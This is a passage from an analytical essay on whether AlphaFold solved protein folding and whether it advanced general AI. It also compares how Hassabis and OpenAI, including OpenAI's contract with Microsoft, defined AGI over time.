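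His demand for 0.3 ångströms looks more like a raised goalpost, because it is roughly ten times stricter than an earlier standard. In 2012, Dill and MacCallum wrote that a predicted structure could be good enough to start a drug-discovery programme if its errors were below 2 to 3 ångströms, and estimated that the best predictions were then accurate enough for about 10% of CASP's targets. Eight years later, AlphaFold 2 met that standard for most of its targets. But Curry had in mind working out exactly how a molecule will fit into a protein, which is harder than starting a programme, and he isn't known to have accepted the looser standard for that purpose.

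AlQuraishi argued that AlphaFold 2 was a solution, and he was careful to say of what. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he lists five problems that people call protein folding:

- predicting the shape of a single domain, which is a compact section of a protein;
- predicting the shape of a whole protein chain;
- predicting the shape of a complex;
- predicting the main shapes that one protein can switch between;
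- predicting the route by which a chain folds.

He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved a version of the problem for whole chains. It could usually place the parts of an ordinary protein to within 3 or 4 ångströms if it had related sequences to work from and the protein didn't need other molecules to hold its shape. He considered complexes and most other difficult cases to be engineering problems, because researchers now knew that a solution was possible and roughly how to find one, though some of these cases might take more work than the original. He was less sure about proteins that switch shape. He excluded the route a protein takes as it folds, which he said might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve. "Honest, thoughtful people can disagree here," he wrote, because it depends on what counts as a solution.

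By February 2022, a journal had published an article titled "Structural biology is solved – now what?". Four structural biologists led by Peter Moore had responded to the general enthusiasm by arguing in *Science* that the protein-folding problem was not yet solved. The crystallographer John Helliwell thought both had gone too far. He reports in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* that Moore and colleagues estimated that even the best predictions were only about as accurate as experimental structures with a resolution of 4 ångströms, which is rather blurred. They also held that solving the problem means predicting structures from "first principles based on the underlying physics and chemistry."

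Helliwell tested their estimate on an enzyme from sheep liver that he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s. He took AlphaFold 2's prediction for the human version and adjusted it to fit X-ray data from the sheep enzyme at a resolution of 2 ångströms. The remaining disagreement between model and data, which crystallographers call the R factor, was 21%, typical for that resolution. He thinks a prediction like this would have saved him about a year.

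This is good evidence that the prediction was useful, but weaker evidence against Moore and colleagues. Helliwell's procedure moved the atoms to fit the data, so the result shows that AlphaFold 2 provided a good starting point more than it shows how accurate the prediction was before he adjusted it. AlphaFold 2 could also have learned from the sheep structure during training, because it had been published in 1995. The membrane protein that Lupas's laboratory solved with AlphaFold 2's help was a better test, because nobody knew its structure.

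The demand for first principles is harder to judge. It is stricter than anything CASP had required for solving structure prediction. Dill and colleagues had written in 2008 that prediction had become as much a problem of inference and machine learning as of physics, and the most successful methods relied heavily on databases. But the demand is a fair condition for understanding the folding code, because the code is about forces. Despite his paper's title, Helliwell doubts that anyone can claim to have solved "structure and dynamics" until prediction programs include realistic forces.

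In 2022, Agard, Bowman and colleagues stated the claim more precisely. *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* calls structure prediction solved but doesn't claim the same for folding. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, made the same distinction when it welcomed AlphaFold as a tremendous advance but wrote that how proteins reach their shapes remained unsolved.

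### What AlphaFold still could not do

AlphaFold's developers and outside groups made their most obvious progress on complexes. Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022) describes how researchers at CASP15, the first round after AlphaFold 2's success, built on DeepMind's system. AlphaFold 3 extended this work to complexes with other molecules, though it improved little on those made only of proteins. AlQuraishi's forecast has held up fairly well here, since much of the progress came from extending an approach that already worked. He also thought the shortage of known structures of complexes might become a serious obstacle, but wouldn't have bet on it.

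Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and a single predicted structure, however accurate, can show only one of them. A prediction could closely match the official structure and still omit the shape that a drug designer needs. AlQuraishi pointed out that most of AlphaFold 2's training examples came from crystals, whereas the inside of a cell "is not a crystal." He thought it more accurate to describe the system as predicting crystal structures than as finding the shape with the lowest energy.

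Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape. Dill and MacCallum report that nearly half of the proteins in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, contain large disordered regions. A biologist studying such a region wants to know the range of shapes it takes and how often it takes each one. GDT is little help here because it compares a prediction with one measured structure.

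A drug designer needs to know where a small molecule binds to a protein and how tightly. AlphaFold 3 helps with the position by predicting the combined structure. Binding strength is a separate quantity, which Dill and MacCallum had named as an unsolved problem in 2012. In 2024 Nazim Bouatta, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, told McDonough that progress in treating diseases since AlphaFold 2 had been slower than some people had expected. He thinks drug discovery also requires a deeper understanding of how proteins move and why some misfold.

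A mutation may change only one of a protein's several hundred amino acids. AlphaFold 2 relies on a large set of related sequences, which look almost the same for the mutated protein as for the original, so it may predict nearly the same shape even if the mutation ruins the protein. AlQuraishi called sensitivity to such small changes a key test of the system. Before CASP14 he would have expected it to do poorly, but afterwards he wasn't sure. McDonough writes that AlphaFold 2 wasn't built to predict mutations.

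Ooka and Arai (2023), in *Accurate prediction of protein folding mechanisms by simple structure-based statistical mechanical models*, write that it is still challenging to predict in detail how proteins fold, especially those with several domains. Their method uses a protein's structure to work out how the chain might have reached it, so AlphaFold could help by supplying structures, as AlQuraishi had thought possible. But it would be hard to repeat AlphaFold's success by training a network directly on measurements of folding, because there is much less data. *Improving the Reliability of Protein Folding Rate Predictions* describes a recent server for predicting folding speeds that used a set of 141 proteins, while DeepMind had more than a thousand times as many structures to learn from.

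### Physics or recall

AlphaFold could have become good at prediction by learning something about the forces in proteins, by reusing patterns from its training examples, or both. It doesn't just look up whole structures, since it also did well on CASP14's free-modelling proteins. But AlQuraishi suggests that it might still depend on its training examples, because laboratories have probably measured nearly every kind of short protein fragment, at least roughly, and a program could assemble a new shape from those pieces.

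Bouatta and AlQuraishi investigated this with OpenFold, a system modelled on AlphaFold 2 that outside researchers can retrain. They looked at the structures it produced at different stages of training. It first made one-dimensional versions of folded proteins, then two-dimensional ones, and finally three-dimensional shapes, which is nothing like the way a protein folds. However, this shows how the network learns, and a trained network might build a particular structure in a different order. AlQuraishi told McDonough that the models miss fundamental facts about the physics of folding that people know, but that he keeps being surprised by how well the models do without them.

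Simulations can record how a protein chain moves under physical forces as it folds, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't do. Researchers using Anton, a supercomputer built to simulate molecules, calculated the forces on every atom of 12 small proteins and watched them fold and unfold more than 400 times. The simulated structures came within 4.5 ångströms of the experimental ones. Dill and MacCallum considered this an important success but noted that such methods worked only for a limited set of small, simple proteins. AlphaFold 2 is much more accurate and can handle much larger proteins.

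In the same review, Dill and MacCallum gave a practical reason to keep working on physics. They thought that methods based on known structures would be of limited use for protein motion, disordered proteins, membrane proteins and drugs that change a protein's shape as they bind, because the databases contained too few examples. Most of that list still looks right, though they wrote it eight years before AlphaFold 2. Membrane proteins may be the exception, judging by the one that Lupas's laboratory solved.

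### Old problems or new goalposts

Judging by the dates, biologists had already identified the problems AlphaFold left unsolved when they announced a solution in 2020. Someone who followed only the headlines might think they made up these problems afterward.

| Problem | Named before AlphaFold 2 | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How proteins join in complexes | Dill and colleagues, 2007 | Much progress, especially since AlphaFold 3 |
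| How a protein changes shape | Dill and colleagues, 2007 | Still unsolved, according to Moult in 2026 |
| What disordered proteins do | Dill and MacCallum, 2012 | A new frontier, according to Agard and colleagues in 2022 |
| How tightly drugs bind | Dill and MacCallum, 2012 | Moult still listed binding as unsolved in 2026 |
| How mutations affect folding speed | Dill and colleagues, 2007 | Outside what AlphaFold 2 predicts |
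| Which route a chain takes | Dill and MacCallum, 2012 | Still difficult, according to Ooka and Arai in 2023 |

Some of these problems had their own competitions. By 2012 researchers were holding blind tests of predictions about how proteins dock with one another and how strongly small molecules bind to them. CASP14 included 22 targets made of several molecules, separate from the single proteins for which AlphaFold 2 became known. Biologists had also known about disordered proteins for years, though Agard and colleagues call them a new frontier.

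Dill's own view changed more noticeably, and well before AlphaFold. When an editor asked him and his colleagues in 2007 to say when the folding problem would be solved, they replied that "the central problems of principle" already had been. Even the puzzle of how proteins fold so fast seemed to them to have a very simple answer. Five years later he and MacCallum wrote that it was no longer useful to ask whether the problem was solved, because folding had become a whole field of research, and they listed nine unsolved problems. AlphaFold 2 clearly dealt with one of these, that nobody could consistently predict protein structures to high accuracy, and it helped with some of the others. Dill and MacCallum were probably right to stop asking, since a field that keeps generating questions is never finished, but if "protein folding" means the whole field, no system can solve it.

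Most of the biologists' objections were published before AlphaFold 2 succeeded, so they do not count as moving the goalposts. The demands for first principles and for much greater precision are doubtful when critics use them to deny that AlphaFold 2 solved the narrower problem CASP had set. The main change after 2020 was in what researchers wanted to work on. AlQuraishi, whose research plans had lost much of their purpose overnight, described this change to McDonough as a realisation that "now we go to bigger problems."

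DeepMind has also dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, according to a Financial Times report that Scientific American followed up in August 2026 with *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. John Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Other team members had joined different Google projects or Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company DeepMind launched. A spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

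Moult told the magazine that the break-up was "not surprising." He said DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had then succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the ideas behind AlphaFold, said she would have done the same, asking, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" But Moult also said that "a whole string" of questions about changing shapes and binding "certainly aren't fully solved yet."

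The team's break-up is weak evidence that the scientific work was complete, because DeepMind may have had other reasons for it. According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. That same week, Google announced that he would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AlphaFold's database and prediction server are still available, and independent groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Moult doubts that losing the team will seriously affect the field, "because other people are now doing it, too."

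## How DeepMind connected AlphaFold to general intelligence

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, quotes Hassabis describing the goal as "to solve intelligence, and then use it to solve everything else." Predicting protein structures seems to be part of "everything else," yet DeepMind learned to do it without first solving intelligence. AlphaFold may therefore have been progress on the second half of the plan but not the first.

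People have made three claims about what AlphaFold means for AI: that it is a valuable use of AI (the tool claim), that its success shows DeepMind's research programme works (the programme claim), and, most boldly, that it was a step toward AGI (the step claim). AlphaFold's accuracy and its popularity with biologists are enough to establish the tool claim. The programme claim also requires that DeepMind's earlier research helped to produce AlphaFold. The step claim requires evidence of what AlphaFold contributed to machines with broader abilities, which a CASP score doesn't provide.

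### What DeepMind claimed between 2018 and 2022

DeepMind's post about the first AlphaFold is dated January 2022, but the text is evidently from December 2018, because the company mentions entering CASP "this year" and cites abstracts from a conference held that month. DeepMind calls AlphaFold its "first significant milestone" in demonstrating that AI research can speed up scientific discovery. Quoted alone, the phrase could sound like a claim of progress toward AGI, since the company exists to build it. In January 2020 DeepMind opened another post of the same title with much the same claim about its new paper in *Nature*, but without the word "milestone."

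DeepMind's announcement of 30 November 2020, after AlphaFold 2's success, does not mention general intelligence. DeepMind wrote of "the stunning potential for AI as a tool to aid fundamental discovery," which is the tool claim almost word for word. It also made a mild version of the programme claim, saying that it had hoped when it started that AI would one day help people understand fundamental scientific problems, and that it was now "starting to see that vision realised."

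Hassabis went a little further at a press briefing, where he said DeepMind's "ultimate vision has been to build general AI" and to use it to accelerate scientific discovery, according to UnHerd's *DeepMind's superhuman intelligence* (2020). About a week later, the company used nearly the same sentence in *Deepmind's Alphafold*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, except that the vision was "to build AI." It then called AlphaFold "the first proof point in this thesis."

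Leaving out "general" changes the claim. AlphaFold can be proof that some kind of AI will accelerate science, which is a reasonable version of the programme claim, but it can't be proof that general AI will, because it isn't general AI. There may be no particular reason for the omission. But someone who had heard Hassabis at the briefing and then read about a "proof point" could easily have concluded that AlphaFold was early proof of the plan to build AGI.

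In 2022, Scientific American published an interview with Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, under the headline *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*. He said DeepMind's mission had always been to develop "general-purpose algorithms" for many kinds of problem, and that it began with games because they were an efficient place to develop and test AI. He added, "The end goal was to develop things like AlphaFold." Hassabis was describing AlphaFold as a goal and general-purpose algorithms as the means of reaching it, whereas a step claim treats AlphaFold as a stage on the way to AGI.

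He also told the magazine that AlphaFold 2 contains 32 component algorithms and that "each of them is needed." If so, the system is far from a general-purpose algorithm applied to proteins. He may have overstated this, since DeepMind found in its own tests that removing some of the parts one at a time did little harm. He called the system "a very good proof of concept" for AI that accelerates science, but did not say that it had brought AGI closer.

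### What journalists added

The science writer Tom Chivers made the boldest claim of this kind in UnHerd on 1 December 2020, arguing that it was becoming "increasingly inaccurate" to call DeepMind's system narrow. As he understood it, the same system could, with fairly minor changes, become superhuman at chess, Go, StarCraft II and Atari games, and now at protein folding.

Chivers misunderstood the system, though he acknowledged that his understanding was inexpert. His argument would otherwise have been a good one, because it rests on a gain in breadth. Kahn had reported the day before that the protein team had given up on the method behind AlphaGo, and that AlphaFold 2 was "completely different" even from the first AlphaFold. Chivers was nearly right about AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo that could learn almost any two-player game with no chance or hidden information. But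 DeepMind had built separate systems for StarCraft and for proteins, so the breadth that impressed him was that of its staff rather than of a single system.

Other writers were more careful about AGI or vaguer about what it means. Williams (2020) wrote in the New Statesman article *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges* that computer scientists remained divided over whether general AI was any closer, but he explained the term as "a sentient machine," which is a different thing. MIT Technology Review wrote that Hassabis had always regarded DeepMind's victories at games as stepping stones, though it described the goal as AI that helps us understand the world. Kahn expected AlphaFold to encourage similar work on dark matter, nuclear fusion and superconductors, which would mean additional specialised tools, perhaps very good ones.

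Lifeboat Foundation's *Demis Hassabis, Nobel Prize winner in Chemistry* (2024) reposts part of an interview that contradicts itself on whether AGI has arrived. The interviewer writes that an architecture Google scientists introduced in 2017 "enabled the development of AGI." But Hassabis, who won the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, says in the headline that AGI still needs a handful of breakthroughs.

### Hassabis's definition of AGI

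A month after the 2024 prize, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, published the essay *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* in Fortune (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024). They describe AGI as a system that can perform "almost any cognitive task at a human level." They write that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 convinced them the techniques were ready for important scientific problems, and they present AlphaFold as the leading example of AI "as a tool." The essay mentions the founding mission to build AGI within a few paragraphs of the success with proteins, but does not claim that one advanced the other.

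Hassabis's definition was stricter by early 2026. In a conversation with Manyika for the journal *Dædalus*, printed in full as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said he had "always" defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Just over a year earlier, he had endorsed the weaker wording "almost any". The change matters because a system that could do almost any cognitive task as well as a typical person, but never produce an original theory of physics, could qualify as AGI under the 2024 wording but would not under the 2026 wording.

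Hassabis was more emphatic in January 2026, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him on stage at Davos (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). Asked about Sam Altman's wish to move on from AGI to superintelligence, he replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and stressed that it requires all human capabilities. A system would have to come up with something like general relativity or create a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and he would add the physical skill of an elite athlete. He said that solving a hard problem in physics or chemistry was not enough, "even like AlphaFold's protein folding."

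Neither he nor the company had called AlphaFold a general intelligence, so he was not taking back an earlier claim. His use of AlphaFold as an example of what falls short is also somewhat more credible because he won a Nobel Prize for it. But his motives may have been partly self-interested. A strict definition of AGI helps a company whose rivals may be about to announce it, while a loose one helps the rivals.

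Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all of this would be superintelligent. Hassabis answered that individual people have done each of these things, so they lie within human intelligence, and that superintelligence would mean something like thinking in fourteen dimensions. His answer is incomplete, because no one person has done them all. A single system that could do the work of both Einstein and Mozart would surpass every person who has ever lived, so Hassabis is comparing it with the combined achievements of many people. He can define AGI that way, but no human being meets that standard.

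### The Einstein test

The definition does at least suggest a test people could run. In the *Dædalus* conversation, Hassabis suggested training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he said. Kanchwala (2026) calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

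Hassabis's test has several strengths. He described it before any machine could pass, it is clear what would count as a pass, and a system can't look up the answer because nobody had written it down yet. But the test would be hard to run properly. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers normally use to train a large model, and any later document included by mistake might reveal the theory. The experimenters also know the answer and could reveal part of it in their questions, for example by asking whether gravity might be related to the geometry of space and time.

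The difficulty of the test also depends on which discoveries the system must make. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that in October Hassabis asked whether a system with the knowledge of 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Those include special relativity, which Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had come close to by another route. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, was a much larger step. A system might well pass the 1905 version of the test and fail the 1915 one, so Hassabis would need to say beforehand which one counts.

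Almost everyone would fail either version, including most physicists. So passing would be strong evidence of one rare ability, but failing would be little evidence that a system lacks ordinary human ones. Hassabis seems aware that one discovery could not settle the matter. He told Manyika that he would want several examples of real invention, and suggested that a machine might invent a game as elegant as Go instead of finding a new strategy for it. After that, he would want researchers to search the system exhaustively for flaws.

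AlphaFold could not attempt the test, because Hassabis chose its question himself. He considers asking the right question the hardest part of science. He told Scientific American that protein folding had been on his private list of suitable problems since the 1990s.

AlphaFold was already a famous success before his forecast shortened in 2026, which suggests that it has little to do with how near he thinks AGI is. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. By October, when he had become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, he expected it in two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, and he still required it to have the brain's full cognitive range. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the change to progress with agents,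 systems that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

### What carried over from AlphaGo

If AlphaFold was a step toward AGI, we might expect it to share its main methods with DeepMind's other systems. Hassabis expected this at first. Kahn writes that in March 2016, while walking through Seoul during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Hassabis told David Silver, who led the team, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding."

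His confidence came partly from Foldit, an online game in which people with no training in biology fold proteins for points. He had heard about it while working at MIT in 2009. The players' structures were sometimes better than those produced by computer programs at the time. At the 2020 briefing, he said that AlphaGo and AlphaFold both relied on something like human insight. Strong Go players often feel that a position is good before they can explain why, and AlphaGo had learned some equivalent of this. If Foldit players had a similar feeling for proteins, perhaps a neural network could learn that too.

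The team's first idea was to reuse AlphaGo's method, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, gradually adjusting to earn more reward. AlphaGo had improved largely by playing against itself. Self-play didn't transfer to proteins, because there was no opponent and no rule for deciding who had won. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn. The team soon found it simpler to use supervised learning, in which a network is trained on examples with correct answers. Biologists had already tried this on proteins, though not nearly as well.

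John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, told Williams that some ideas could be traced from AlphaGo to AlphaFold but that the systems were "quite different." He described the team's approach as "very pragmatic," saying that they wanted something that worked and that "it's not about solving it in the right way." That attitude is sensible for anyone who wants protein structures, but it makes AlphaFold weaker evidence for a particular route to AGI, since the team was willing to change methods whenever something else worked better.

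The table compares the two finished systems.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of training | Games between people, then games against itself | Measured protein structures, then its own predictions |
| How it knows it did well | It wins | Its structure matches the measured one |
| How it copes with too many possibilities | Looks ahead from the most promising moves | Refines one structure over a few passes |
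| What its designers supplied | The rules of Go | Geometry, some chemistry and a search for related proteins |

AlphaFold 2's training on its own predictions only slightly resembles AlphaGo's games against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner of each practice game, however odd the moves, so AlphaGo could learn things that appeared in no human game. When AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein shape that nobody has measured, the only check on the prediction is its own confidence estimate.

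Hassabis still sees a deeper similarity. He told Manyika that a Go board has about 10^170 possible positions, and that a computer can't try them all, just as it can't try every shape a protein could take. Both systems do most of their computing during training, which gives them a compressed model of which possibilities are plausible, so they need to consider only those. He thinks the same approach may work for most natural systems, because anything that has survived for a long time must have some stable structure that a network can learn.

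The two systems probably do share this ability to narrow down possibilities, but the description is very abstract. McCarthy had asked for selective search in chess programs decades earlier, and a good librarian also skips shelves that are unlikely to hold the right book. If narrowing down possibilities makes AlphaFold progress toward AGI, the same is true of a great deal of ordinary software.

One of the more concrete things that carried over is attention, which AlphaFold 2 uses to compare related sequences. Researchers introduced it in 2014 for machine translation, and in 2017 Google scientists made it the basis of the architecture that language models now use. In the interview that Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Hassabis said it took several years to work out how to use that type of algorithm and fit it into "hybrid systems like AlphaFold." AlphaFold therefore shares a technical ancestor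 with today's chatbots but not with Deep Blue.

General expertise in machine learning also helped. Before 2018, most researchers trained networks to predict whether two amino acids touch, which seemed natural to biologists because they cared most about contact. DeepMind's engineers preferred to predict the distance between the two, because a network can learn more from a range of distances than from a yes or no. Pushmeet Kohli, who ran the company's science division, told Kahn that this was immediately obvious to specialists in deep learning. But Jinbo Xu, who had pioneered deep learning for predicting contacts, independently came up with a similar method.

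DeepMind also organised its AlphaFold research the way it had organised earlier projects. Hassabis alternates between what he calls "strike mode," in which a team improves an existing system as much as it can, and "creative mode," in which he lets performance fall while people try strange ideas. He had seen the same pattern of plateaus and leaps with Go and StarCraft. After the 2018 round of CASP, the team started again. Jumper remembers three months without improvement, while Hassabis remembers things getting worse for six months to a year. Hassabis credits the earlier projects with giving him the courage to continue.

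The AlphaFold team began with about half a dozen generalists and eventually grew to twenty. Jumper told Williams that he was one of only two members with a background in biology. DeepMind could move talented people from games to proteins within a few years, which is good evidence for the programme claim. It is poor evidence for the step claim, because the general intelligence was the researchers' own, and neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold can do the other's task.

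### The Mathematical Olympiad

DeepMind's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad is a useful comparison, because the company used specialised systems first and then a general one. The contest sets six very hard problems for school students each year. In July 2024 DeepMind gave that year's problems to AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and to a separate geometry program. Together they solved four, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

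AlphaProof resembles AlphaGo more closely than AlphaFold does. Like the rules of a game, a proof checker can determine automatically whether an attempt has succeeded, so a system can practise on large numbers of problems and learn from the results. Reinforcement learning therefore suited formal mathematics but not protein-structure prediction, which had no comparable automatic check.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's general-purpose model, solved five of the six problems on the 2025 exam and reached the gold-medal standard. DeepMind reported that the model had worked entirely in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Hassabis, however, said in *Dædalus* that the model converts each problem into formal language and revises a proof until it is verifiably correct. That sounds more like AlphaProof, and the endnote to his answer cites a paper on formal proof,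 so he or his editors may have mixed up the two systems. The difference matters for judging progress toward AGI, because a general model that can write its own proof in words can do the specialized system's task by itself, while one that needs a formal checker still depends on part of that system.

Even the 2025 result is limited evidence of general ability. Hassabis told Manyika that current systems can solve Olympiad problems and then make mistakes in elementary mathematics when the wording of a question changes slightly. A human medallist would rarely do that. The gold medal is still evidence of breadth that AlphaProof's silver could not provide, because the same family of models also writes letters and computer programs.

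A comparable result for proteins would be a general model that took a new amino acid sequence and returned an accurate structure without calling AlphaFold or a similar program. There is no well-known result of this kind, and variants of AlphaFold dominated most of the 2024 round of CASP. One likely reason is that language models learn mostly from words, and a proof can be written in words, whereas a protein structure is a list of thousands of positions in space. AlphaFold can also look up related sequences, which a general model could not do without outside tools.

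A general model could run AlphaFold and report the answer. A biologist might not care how the model got the answer, but anyone assessing the model should. The test would cover AlphaFold as well as the model, so a correct answer would be evidence that the model can choose the right program and use it properly, not that it can predict protein structures on its own.

AGI might not need to do better than that. People use calculators and microscopes, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. At Davos, Hassabis said he was sure that large general models would be a key component of AGI and was unsure only whether they would be all of it. He is interested in hybrid systems and gave AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples. If AGI turns out to be a general model with a collection of specialist programs, AlphaFold might be one of those programs. It would be a useful tool, but the generality would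 still come from the model that decides when to use it.

### How far AlphaFold counts as progress toward AGI

Defenders of the step claim have a better argument than the CASP score. Before 2020, many experts thought that accurate structure prediction would require modeling the physics in detail, and AlQuraishi expected the improvement from AlphaFold's 2018 results to take ten years. A small team, mostly without training in biology, did it in two with neural networks and public data. The network learned some of the chemistry from the data. If learning from data were suited only to games and pictures, we would have expected it to get stuck on proteins as earlier methods had. AlphaFold 2's success should therefore make us somewhat more confident that the same broad approach will work in other fields where people believe a special theory is necessary. Most forecasts of AGI assume something like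 this.

AlphaFold may also have helped DeepMind to survive. The company lost £470 million in 2018, and Williams thought the breakthrough might quieten doubts about its future for a while. A laboratory trying to build AGI needs a patient owner, so a prestigious success could bring AGI nearer even if its methods are useless for building it. It would be odd to call this scientific progress toward general intelligence, though, because income from an unrelated business could also keep the laboratory going.

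The argument from learning is better, but Hassabis's account of how DeepMind picks scientific problems limits how far we can take it. He told Manyika that a suitable problem has an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Proteins met all three conditions unusually well, thanks to decades of laboratory work. AlphaFold is evidence that learning will succeed on other problems that meet these conditions, but much of what he wants from AGI does not. There is no collection of scientific revolutions comparable to the roughly 170,000 protein structures AlphaFold trained on, and nobody can specify the score that a new theory of physics or a new kind of painting should maximise.

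At Davos, Hassabis also listed abilities that are still missing, including continual learning (learning after training has finished), better memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. He called learning "synonymous with intelligence" and said that the general part of AGI is being able to learn in any domain. AlphaFold, which won him a Nobel Prize, does not keep learning as biologists use it, and it does not plan. When Kantrowitz pressed him on continual learning, he pointed to AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plays board games. So by Hassabis's own criteria, AlphaZero is a stronger candidate than AlphaFold for a step toward AGI.

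AlphaFold applied attention and several training methods from general machine-learning research to proteins. To have been a step toward AGI in the technical sense, it should also have contributed something that made a general system better. Hassabis doesn't name any such contribution in either of his long 2026 interviews, though an example would have helped his case. Perhaps there is one in Gemini that DeepMind has not described. The claim that AlphaFold was a step toward AGI would be much stronger if DeepMind could show that a technique first developed for AlphaFold had improved Gemini at something unrelated to proteins.

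## How companies changed what they mean by AGI

Hassabis changed the wording of his definition in essays and interviews, where no money depended on it. OpenAI's definition of AGI was part of its contract with Microsoft for almost seven years. During most of that time, a declaration that AGI had arrived could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and the two companies renegotiated the terms more than once. Many of OpenAI's documents are now public, so we can compare the standards it has used and see whether it moved the goalposts.

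### The charter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 and still on its website in June 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person to qualify, but it must do better than people, not just match them, and work without constant supervision. Economically valuable work includes plumbing and nursing as well as tasks at a computer. OpenAI doesn't explain how to measure "most," and counting by hours worked would give cleaning and farming much more weight than counting by wages. The company also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a system has met the definition.

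Journalists soon began to paraphrase the definition. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it correctly but then explained that OpenAI wanted "to make machines smarter than people," although the definition is about work. Fortune has since printed two conflicting versions. Fortune (2025) set the threshold at most economically valuable cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, set it at all economically valuable work. In both versions a system can qualify by matching human performance, whereas the charter requires it to outperform people. The changes were probably just loose paraphrase, since the journalists had no obvious reason to move the goalposts.

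OpenAI has also defined AGI loosely. When it announced a new legal structure for raising capital in 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* of "automated systems" rather than the charter's "highly autonomous" ones. In a court filing of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans," without saying at what. Read literally, that includes the chess computer Deep Blue. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, lists another OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." The lawyers who wrote the filing were probably summarising the company's mission, not trying to lower the standard. But OpenAI has used at least three definitions, so it can't easily accuse its critics of changing the definition.

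In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI. *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counts two mentions of AGI in them, compared with twelve in the 2018 charter. The new principles also omit the charter's promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. The promise would typically apply once a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can tell when it applies without agreeing on what AGI is, so a vague definition makes it hard to hold OpenAI to the promise. The original charter, including the promise, remained on the website.

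### The contract with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 agreement became public as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page document defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI was achieved. OpenAI gained most from this clause, because it could take Microsoft's money without giving Microsoft commercial rights to AGI.

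OpenAI also controlled the timing, since it alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The newsletter enlightenedspectator points out that this power belonged to whichever board was in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman without telling Microsoft beforehand, then reinstated him under pressure from employees and investors. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat on the board.

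A 2023 agreement made the test stricter. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison asks whether AGI now simply meant that much profit. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the money. Profit alone would let a very successful narrow product count as AGI, but requiring both conditions rules that out.

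The condition is odd even as an addition, because profits depend on competitors, prices and the cost of electricity. The same model might count as AGI while OpenAI had no competitors and stop counting once competition forced prices down. The test requires only the ability to generate the profits, but that ability is hard to demonstrate without earning them. The amount was based on what investors were owed, not on any theory of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included a target return of similar size.

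The profit test benefited Microsoft because it made an early declaration of AGI much harder. OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, expected no annual profit before 2029. The public could read only the charter's definition until The Information reported that OpenAI had privately agreed to a stricter one.

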